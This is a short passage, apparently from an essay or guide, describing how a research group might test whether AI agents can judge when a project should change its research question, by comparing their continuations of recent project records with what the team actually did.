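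A group can also test whether agents are ready for a larger part in this decision. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a finished research project, too recent to be in the model's training data, and comparing how they continue it with what people did. A research head could choose a project in which the team eventually changed its question, give the agent the notes from the start of the project until a month before the change, and check whether it notices the problem and proposes something the team would have wanted to try. The group should also include some projects whose question turned out to be sound, because otherwise an agent that always recommends a new question would pass.
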